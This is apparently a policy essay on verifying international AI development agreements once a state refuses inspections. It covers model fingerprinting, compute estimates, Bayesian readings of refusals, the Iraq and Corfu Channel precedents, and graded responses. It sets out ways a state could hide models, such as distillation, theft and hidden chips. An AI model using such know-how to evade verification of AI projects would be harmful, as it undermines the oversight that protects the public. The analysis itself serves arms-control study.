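| Test | What the examiner needs | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | The file and the lodged hash | Any change breaks the match |
| Comparing weights | Both files | Ordinary further training leaves the connection visible |
| Comparing answers with those of unrelated models | Access to question all of them | Small changes usually leave enough resemblance |
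| One-word profiles | A few dozen answers and an earlier profile | The new version may look like a different model |

Even comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model from random weights on another model's answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* explicitly treats the resulting model as independent of the original. A state could therefore copy many of a foreign model's abilities without leaving a trace in the weights.

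### Checking outputs against the declared weights

Inspectors who have a model's weights, a question and the recorded answer can rerun the question and check whether the answer matches. But the same weights can produce different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, but it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. *DiFR* (2025) explains that AI chips change the order depending on how many other requests they are handling. In one experiment that Parikh cites, a model set to give its most likely answer every time produced 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests.

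Engineers can remove most of this variation. *EigenAI* (2026) used software that always adds numbers in the same order, and every repeated run matched exactly across different machines with the same type of chip. None of the runs matched between an H100 and an A100, Nvidia's earlier model. Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation, including deliberate randomness and rare hardware errors, and think developers can deal with all of them fairly simply.

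An inspectorate should therefore keep some chips of every type that a state declares, along with the exact software the state runs on them. Once the state refuses to cooperate, the inspectorate can rerun past computations only if it already has the weights, but few governments would leave their best model with foreigners. Recorded data traffic helps only if the state produces the original data.

### Models that outsiders can't question

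A government may use its most capable model only internally, where outsiders cannot query it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests judging such a model by its effects, for example sudden growth in automation. This works best when the state uses the model widely in its economy or armed forces. The paper warns that AI research and hacking, two of the most important uses, may be hard to notice from outside.

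According to the paper, intelligence about secret models would come mainly from people: spies, whistleblowers, careless staff and interviews by an international authority. Only interviews need the state's permission. An informant might be able to help without smuggling out a terabyte of data. If inspectors had recorded the declared model's one-word answers to forty questions before the state stopped cooperating, an employee with access to the internal model could ask it the same questions and carry the answers out on a slip of paper. Poor agreement between the two sets of answers would suggest that the state was using a different model, although a system prompt or a little further training might also explain it. Nobody appears to have tried this with a secret model.

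Intelligence agencies might also obtain text that the model wrote. Bruckner cites a study in which researchers could tell 97 percent of the time which of five models had written a full chat response. If the model were secret, agencies would have nothing to compare the text with unless someone had collected samples earlier. People may also edit a model's text before they send it.

Verifiers could also steal the weights and test them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions this as a substitute for secure inspections. They could compare the stolen file with the lodged hash, but a match would not rule out a better model elsewhere.

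### Estimating models from computing power

Other governments can also work out which models a state could have trained with the chips it has. The computation for a training run is roughly

C = 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Large 4 uses only 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters at a time. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reports that Mistral says it used 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips for the training. If each is two and a half times as fast as an H100 and achieves 40 percent of full speed, they can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is enough for about 95 trillion tokens. They would need ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations, so if a state had only these chips and claimed to have trained a model of that size in the spring, other governments would have good reason to doubt it.

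This reasoning lets us estimate the limit on what a state can train from scratch. It is much weaker evidence of what models the state holds, because there are ways to get a model that take less compute.

The easiest way to get a model is to download one. Mistral publishes the weights of Large 4 for anyone to use, so a state that has never trained a large model can have it within hours and then adapt it. Further training on 100 billion tokens would take about 3 × 10²² operations, only 3 percent of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. A thousand H100s running at 40 percent of full speed could finish it in 22 hours.

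A state can also steal a model that its developer keeps secret. The state would then have a model that took months to train on somebody else's chips, and its own electricity use and chip purchases would not reveal this.

Distillation takes more work but leaves the state with a model of its own. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of Large 4's output, so 100 billion tokens of training material would cost $210,000. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on them would then take 3 × 10²² operations. The new model would probably be weaker than the original, but it could be much better than one the state had trained alone with the same computing power. Output from the best closed models costs more, and their owners may notice such heavy use.

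A cautious government should therefore assume that a state which has stopped cooperating has at least the best open-weight model, and allow for the possibility that it has stolen a better one. The government can be more confident about how much work the state's models can do, because stolen and downloaded models need chips too. With 100,000 H100s, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the state could generate at most about 17 trillion tokens a day. Smaller distilled models would raise that limit, since a model that uses half as many parameters for each token needs roughly half the computation.

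### Declarations worth asking for

If cooperation may end, the most useful declarations are those that others can compare with evidence outside the state's control. An agreement could ask for the following about every large model, as soon as its training ends:

- The chips, dates and amount of computation used to train it. Other governments can compare these with supply records and with the power capacity of the site.
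- The number and location of the chips that run it, for the same reason.
- Hashes of the finished weights and the main checkpoints, computed from the files alone and stored in several countries. With these, anyone can recognise a leaked file.
- Its answers to a few hundred short questions. Inspectors should collect them in a closed room and keep the questions secret, so that the state can't train the model to answer them differently.
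- The model it derives from, if any. Outsiders may be able to test this later through a public service.

Most of this would reveal little about how the model works. The state would have to submit new hashes and answers after every significant update, which may be every few weeks for a commercial model. It could reasonably ask to exempt minor changes, but it could also use the exemption to hide a series of small improvements. The agreement could limit this by capping the total computation used for updates since the last declaration, although inspectors could check that figure only while they had access to the chips.

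A list of every copy is much less useful, because it could be out of date within minutes and nobody could confirm that it was complete. A statement that the state holds no other large models also gives little assurance, but it is easy to include. If a leaked file later contradicts it, the other parties can show that the state broke a specific promise.

Governments should be most careful about promises to delete a model. Suppose a state offers to delete a dangerous model in return for an end to export controls. The other parties could watch it destroy a drive, but they couldn't confirm that no copies remained. They could instead ask the state to hand over the chips needed to run the model widely, which inspectors can count as they leave the country.

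## What a refusal proves, and how other states can respond

When a state turns inspectors away, how strongly the refusal suggests guilt depends mainly on how often states with nothing to hide would also refuse. Some governments will treat the refusal as an admission of guilt.

### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 cases in which a state is asked to admit inspectors. Suppose that the state is cheating in 10 percent of them, that a cheating state refuses 90 percent of the time, and that a complying state refuses 30 percent of the time. Then 90 of the 100 cheating states refuse, and so do 270 of the 900 complying ones. Among the 360 refusals, the share that comes from cheating states is

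90 / 360 = 25%

The refusal has raised the chance of cheating from 10 to 25 percent, so the state is still probably complying.

Suppose the other governments then search from outside, using a method that would find a violation 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. They would expose 54 of the 90 cheating states. If they find nothing, the state is one of the 36 cheats they missed or one of the 270 complying states, and the chance that it is cheating falls to

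36 / (36 + 270) ≈ 12%

That is nearly where they started. But the search lowers suspicion only if it could have found the kind of violation they are worried about. If they fear a site with 1,000 chips, and satellites would find such a site 5 percent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers their suspicion only from 25 percent to 24 percent.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if the state is cheating than if it is complying. If a cheating state would refuse 90 percent of the time and a complying state 30 percent of the time, the ratio for a refusal is 90 / 30 = 3. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, because no agreement exists for states to break. The 30 percent figure matters most.

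| Complying states that refuse | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cheating after a refusal | After a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 67% | 44% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 29% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 12% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 6% |
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 4% |

By comparison, varying the assumed refusal rate of cheating states from 60 to 100 percent changes the 25 percent estimate only to between 18 and 27 percent. Most cheating states can be expected to refuse, so analysts learn more by studying why honest governments refuse.

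The starting estimate also matters. A rival that put the chance of cheating at 50 percent before the refusal would raise it to 75 percent, while an ally that started at 1 percent would raise it to only 3 percent. The two governments could therefore vote differently on how to respond, even if they agreed on how strongly a refusal suggests cheating.

Admitting inspectors is also evidence that a state is complying. In the same figures, only 10 of the 640 states that admit inspectors are cheating, or 1.6 percent. If analysts become more suspicious when a state refuses inspectors, they have to become less suspicious when it admits them, even before the inspectors have looked at anything.

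### Innocent reasons to refuse

A complying state may refuse because inspectors could learn its secrets. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that better monitoring can make this problem worse. He imagines a US-Chinese agreement under which both countries declare every training run above a certain size. To check that a run stayed below the limit, the other side might ask how many chips are in a building, how they are connected and how busy they are. It could then work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Even a series of totals alone could show how often a company runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable the country's chips are.

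Better analysis helps the monitoring side find violations, but it also lets that side extract more secrets from the same data. A cautious government has to allow for what an adversary might infer years later from stored records. It therefore offers less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads its rival to ask for more access. Daley proposes designing each monitoring channel so that the compliance result can be separated from all other information, and so that the inspected state can check what information has left the site. He admits that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

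Daley bases his argument on the history of arms control rather than on any trial with data centers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states, and Daley borrows their contrast between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are easy to recognise and are separate from civilian life, while the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley places AI computing between the two because a big cluster is easy to recognise but may serve customers, researchers and spies at once.

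If engineers managed to protect secrets, a refusal would also be stronger evidence of cheating. For example, if the protection cut the refusal rate among complying states from 30 to 10 percent, the chance that a refusing state was cheating would rise from 25 to 50 percent.

Fear of attack is another innocent reason to refuse, and Iran gives it for keeping inspectors away from its bombed sites. An attacker could use a list of data centers to choose targets, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which allows strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, would make governments more nervous about handing one over. States also refuse in order to bargain. When Russia stopped New START inspections, it had complaints about sanctions and Ukraine, and access was one of the few things it could withhold.

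Other governments can test these explanations by offering to remove the stated problem. If the state says it fears spies, they can propose inspectors from neutral countries, or covers over unrelated equipment. Suppose that 80 percent of refusing cheats would turn down such an offer, but only 20 percent of refusing states that comply. Then 72 of the 90 cheats and 54 of the 270 complying states refuse twice, and the chance of cheating rises to

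72 / (72 + 54) ≈ 57%

A second refusal can therefore be stronger evidence than the first, provided the offer really did deal with the objection.

### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared some of what it had and hid the rest. According to a 2006 CIA review quoted by Time, Iraq's leaders seem to have panicked when the inspections proved more intrusive than expected. They secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence that it had existed.

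That made Iraq more compliant but left it unable to prove its compliance. It kept hiding its past biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq handed over large quantities of documents. By the time the UN withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, they had supervised the destruction of many weapons, but Iraq still couldn't show that it had destroyed everything it had made.

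There were no inspections for the next four years. According to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, American intelligence received very little new information in that time, so analysts worked largely from old suspicions.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had handled the North Korean case at the IAEA. Blix (2003) reported in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that they had by then made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice and nearly always with prompt access. They had found a small number of empty chemical munitions that Iraq should have declared, and established that one of its declared missiles could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres.

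Blix distinguished between cooperation on process, such as opening doors, and cooperation on substance, which meant explaining what had happened to the missing weapons. Iraq was doing well on process but poorly on substance. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were "unaccounted for". Blix warned the Council not to conclude that the agent existed, but he did not rule it out. Iraq proposed technical tests to establish how much anthrax and nerve-agent ingredient it had poured into the ground in 1991, but Blix's experts doubted that the tests would work after so long. Two days before the briefing, Iraq also sent a list of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons.

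The invasion began five weeks after Blix's briefing. In June he told the Council that his teams had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programmes, though long lists of missing items remained (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003).

The United States then sent its own investigators, the Iraq Survey Group, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to its head (Duelfer, *Finding the Truth*). They could go anywhere and question captured officials. They concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The group also thought Saddam had wanted to be able to start again once sanctions ended. In January 2005 the CIA formally withdrew most of its claims about chemical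 weapons. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reports that the agency attributed the withdrawal largely to later events and to direct access to Iraqi people, sites and papers.

The 2006 review of the agency's reasoning, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), found that most of Iraq's statements were true by late 1995 (passage reproduced in SASS Institute, 2012). Analysts had not spent enough time considering that Iraq might be telling the truth, because it had lied so often before. They even took its clumsy but genuine moves towards openness as confirmation that it was able and willing to hide things. In the worked example this is an arithmetic error, because refusal and cooperation can't both make cheating more likely.

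Saddam's motives for keeping inspectors out were hard to see from Washington. He told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react. Few analysts would have listed wanting Iran to think he was armed among the innocent reasons for refusing inspections.

Governments' suspicion of Iraq in 1996 was reasonable, because it had concealed an entire biological programme for four years. But Iraq had no way to clear itself of charges about material it had destroyed without witnesses. A state that secretly scrapped 50,000 undeclared chips would create the same problem, because its chip balance would always show them as missing. An AI agreement could reduce that danger by allowing late declarations without penalty for a limited period and by counting chips as destroyed only if inspectors saw it happen.

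### Inference in law

A leading case in international law concerns evidence that one state controls and another needs. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Forty-five sailors died, according to the International Court of Justice's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Britain could not investigate freely on Albania's coast, and Albania said it knew nothing about the mines.

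In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state isn't responsible for an act merely because it happened on its territory, and that control of the territory doesn't shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps the victim state from obtaining direct proof, the court allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

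Two sets of facts convinced the court that Albania had known about the mines:

- Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on British ships that May. After the minefield came to light, it protested about the British navy but not about whoever had laid mines in its waters, and it opened no investigation.
- The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. The court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past one lookout post on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and saw it clearly.

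By 11 votes to 5, the judges held Albania responsible because it had failed to warn the ships. They did not find that Albania had laid the mines, or that it had colluded with Yugoslavia, as Britain alleged. They said the evidence was not certain enough for a charge that serious.

The reasoning would work fairly well for a large hidden data center. If satellites showed a 100-megawatt site with its own substation and military guards, and foreign records showed AI servers delivered to the town, the government could hardly claim not to know about it. The reasoning would work less well for a secret training run, because outside evidence would seldom rule out every innocent use of the chips. A refusal to admit inspectors would justify relying on indirect evidence, but other governments would still have to find that evidence, because the refusal would not be enough by itself.

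Judges have disagreed about how much indirect evidence of this kind can prove. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* questions whether it can make a state responsible at all. Another dissenter, Judge Zoričić, argued that Albania's odd behaviour proved little because its government was new and inexperienced. The court drew no adverse conclusion when Britain withheld its naval orders on grounds of secrecy.

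The same issue came up in 2007, when the court decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia had supplied edited records of its Supreme Defence Council, and the judges did not demand full copies. Analysts criticised that decision in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (2007). The court's vice-president thought the judges should have demanded full copies and, if Serbia still refused, drawn inferences more freely (Al-Khasawneh, *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*).

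*Corfu Channel* also limits what other states may do to get evidence. In November 1946 the British navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure them as proof. The judges unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, and said that a right to seize evidence by force would in practice belong to the most powerful states. They still relied on the mines as evidence. A government that broke into a foreign data center might likewise be able to use what it found, but still be held responsible for violating the other state's sovereignty.

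The court can hear such a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, as Britain and Albania did. A government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to agree. Even a ruling may take decades to have any effect. Albania did not settle the compensation it owed Britain until the 1990s. An inspectorate doesn't need to meet the court's standard of proof. Under the nuclear rules, it can report, without accusing anyone of a violation, that it is unable to verify a declaration.

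### When cheating pays

An agreement deters secret cheating if

p × K > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, K the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. Suppose the gain is worth 10 to a state and exposure would cost it 20. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 50 percent.

Inspectors don't need a perfect instrument to reach that level. Three independent methods that each have a 30 percent chance of catching the state have a combined chance of

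1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

A longer violation is also harder to hide, because the state has to keep avoiding mistakes. If the chance of detection is 5 percent each month, the chance of going undetected for a year is 54 percent.

A state that cheats secretly has to appear compliant, so it must fake readings, prepare staff for interviews and explain every odd delivery. A state that openly refuses can drop most of this effort. It may still hide the site, but it can unplug a power meter rather than worry about setting off an alarm, and its officials don't have to keep their stories consistent.

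Suppose the chance of detection under full monitoring is 70 percent. The expected penalty for cheating is then 0.7 × 20 = 14, which is more than the gain of 10. If the state expels the inspectors and the chance of detection falls to 20 percent, the expected penalty drops to 4, and cheating brings a net gain of 6. To keep cheating unprofitable, the other states would have to impose a penalty of more than 6 for the refusal itself.

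The required penalty may be higher still, because getting caught can harm a state less after it has refused. Its reputation has already suffered, and other governments can't suspend chip sales they have already suspended. If the loss from exposure is 10 instead of 20, the expected loss falls to 2 and the penalty for refusing has to exceed 8.

Penalties for refusing would also punish complying states, which make up three quarters of the states that refuse in the worked example. But a penalty would give a complying state more reason to find a way to let inspectors in. The remaining refusals would then be better evidence of cheating, as long as the penalty didn't deter states from joining.

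### How much hidden computing matters

The members of an agreement can't find every chip, so they have to decide how large a violation they must be able to detect. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. The agency also sets timeliness goals based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect a loss within one month for material that is nearly ready to use, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

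For AI, the quantity and the deadline depend on each other, since a smaller stock of chips can do the same work by running longer. The natural unit is therefore the chip-day. At 40 percent of full speed, an H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

The table shows how long different hidden stocks would need. The last column subtracts the 22 days in the example timetable for requests and inspection demands, which ended with a report to the Security Council.

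| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time left to notice the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 267 days |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 68 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 7 days |
| 320,000 | 9 days | None |

If the members took 10²⁶ operations in 90 days as their standard, the significant quantity would be about 32,000 chips. Satellites would have a fair chance of spotting that many in one building, but a much smaller chance if the state had spread them over several. Supply records probably wouldn't show that the chips were missing. Even with complete lists of serial numbers, the chip balance in the earlier example would reliably reveal a gap only if it reached about 95,000 chips.

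The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ operations. At that limit, the significant quantity would be only about 320 chips, far fewer than anyone can detect from outside. They set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Some existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

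The time limit matters more for AI than for uranium in one respect, because inspectors who find missing uranium late may still be able to recover it, but a finished model can be copied within minutes. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that a system that detects a training run only after the model has been copied provides "information, not a warning". He recommends monitoring during training, with rapid challenges and consequences agreed in advance.

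An absolute number of chips may also be the wrong measure if the fear is that a secret project will overtake the leaders. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions left open by its scenario, gives a best guess for how long AI systems would spend speeding up their own development. With a tenth of the computing power, that period would last about six times as long, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same ratio held for larger gaps, a project with a thirtieth of the power would need about 14 times as long. On that view, 32,000 hidden chips are a serious concern if legal projects have 100,000 chips but a minor one if they have 10 million. Nobody has observed such a period, and a stolen model or a new method could make the estimate wrong.

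Both the quantity and the deadline would need regular revision. If training methods became twice as efficient in a year, 16,000 chips could do what 32,000 did before. Daley adds that models can gain abilities from more computation during use, without a new training run, and a limit on training would not cover those gains.

The choice is ultimately political. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. According to Daley, no seismologist had calculated either one. The two states failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Opponents of a test ban also argued, correctly, that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, but they usually assumed that everything would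 go right for the cheat. Somebody will make the same kind of argument about 320 chips in a basement, and negotiators will need an agreed threshold to answer it.

### Graded responses

A government deciding how to react has to weigh the harm of acting against a complying state against the harm of letting a cheat continue. If the first is c and the second b, acting is worthwhile when the chance of cheating exceeds

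c / (b + c)

Suppose that wrongly suspending chip sales does 1 unit of harm and that a justified suspension prevents 4. The threshold for suspending sales is then 20 percent. The 25 percent chance after a refusal exceeds that threshold, but the 12 percent chance after a search that finds nothing does not. For an air strike, a mistake might do 20 units of harm and a justified strike might prevent 5, which gives a threshold of 80 percent. No refusal in the table comes close to 80 percent without other evidence.

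This calculation applies to punishing a violation. States can also agree that any refusal will lead to a suspension, whatever the reason, so that they don't need to estimate the likelihood of guilt. Their aim would be to ensure that a state is no better off for refusing, as in the deterrence example.

| Response | What could end it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding of "unable to verify" | A successful inspection | The state retaliates by cutting remaining access |
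| Suspended chip sales | Records or visits that explain the discrepancy | More smuggling and domestic production |
| Suspended cloud access | The same, within hours | The provider loses sight of the state's work |
| Matching suspension of reports and visits | The state resumes its own | The whole agreement collapses |

**A public finding** is easy for the inspectorate to issue and gives other governments a common basis for acting. Its effects depend on how states respond. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran immediately stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access they had been using. The Council later imposed sanctions. The Board's 1993 finding on North Korea led to negotiations, though North Korea had already announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An inspectorate should therefore expect to lose some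 access when it publishes a finding, and should finish any visits and copy any records it can beforehand.

**Suspending chip sales** works best against a state that has no other supplier. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, ended its nuclear cooperation. This slowed India down but eventually made it more independent. It finished a partly built Canadian-designed power reactor itself, years late, and went on to build more. China's chip industry could follow a similar path. A suspension also doesn't affect the chips a state already has. If a state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents was importing 25,000 a month, stopping imports for three months would leave it with 7 percent less than it would otherwise have had.

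**Cutting off rented chips** takes effect much faster, because the provider can close an account in minutes and reopen it just as quickly. Governments have little experience of using this against a state, but companies have done something similar on a small scale. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner under European sanctions, and restored them within days after Nayara went to court. The incident also strengthened calls in India for domestic providers. A foreign provider can see how much computing its customer uses, and closing the account would end that. Capping the account and demanding more disclosure may therefore be wiser, at least while the evidence is weak.

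Under **matching suspension**, other states stop giving the refusing state the reports and visits it has stopped providing. The United States did this to Russia under New START in 2023, and Russia did not resume participation. This response is safer in a treaty with many members, because the rest can keep exchanging data with each other. In December 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. NATO members kept sending it data for almost four years, then stopped, but continued to exchange data with the other members. The treaty kept operating among them until 2023.

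Suspending the limits themselves is much more dangerous. In February 2019 the United States, which had accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, suspended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Russia suspended it the next day, and by August the treaty had ended. If a state refused inspectors under an AI agreement and the others responded by resuming unlimited training, they would start a race that the refusing state might have wanted or might have been trying to avoid. They could instead keep their own limits for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and announce in advance what would make them reconsider.

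Each of these steps may look to the refusing state like preparation for something worse. It may then hide its data centers better, which other governments would take as further evidence of guilt. An agreement can slow this spiral by stating the steps and their triggers in advance and by keeping a private channel open for the state to explain itself. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the responses governments could use before any attempt to disrupt a project, but their draft leaves governments to decide which to use, and when, during a crisis.

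**Terms for return** are easy to neglect, but without them a state has less reason to cooperate, as happened with Iraq. Under the Security Council's 1991 resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi oil would end when Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met those obligations. The next year Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy. After that Iraq had little to gain from complying, though it had many other reasons for cooperating badly. The process worked better with Syria, whose rights the OPCW's members suspended in 2021 over specific failures and restored in 2026 after a new government had declared the missing items and opened the sites.

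For AI, the terms could require a new count of chips at the declared sites, the records from the period without inspections, and an explanation of any chips that foreign suppliers had sold but inspectors could not find. Sales could resume in stages as the state met each condition. The agreement should also specify how large an unexplained discrepancy the other states will accept. If they demanded an account of every chip, or proof that no copy of a deleted model survived, an honest state could fail, as Iraq did.
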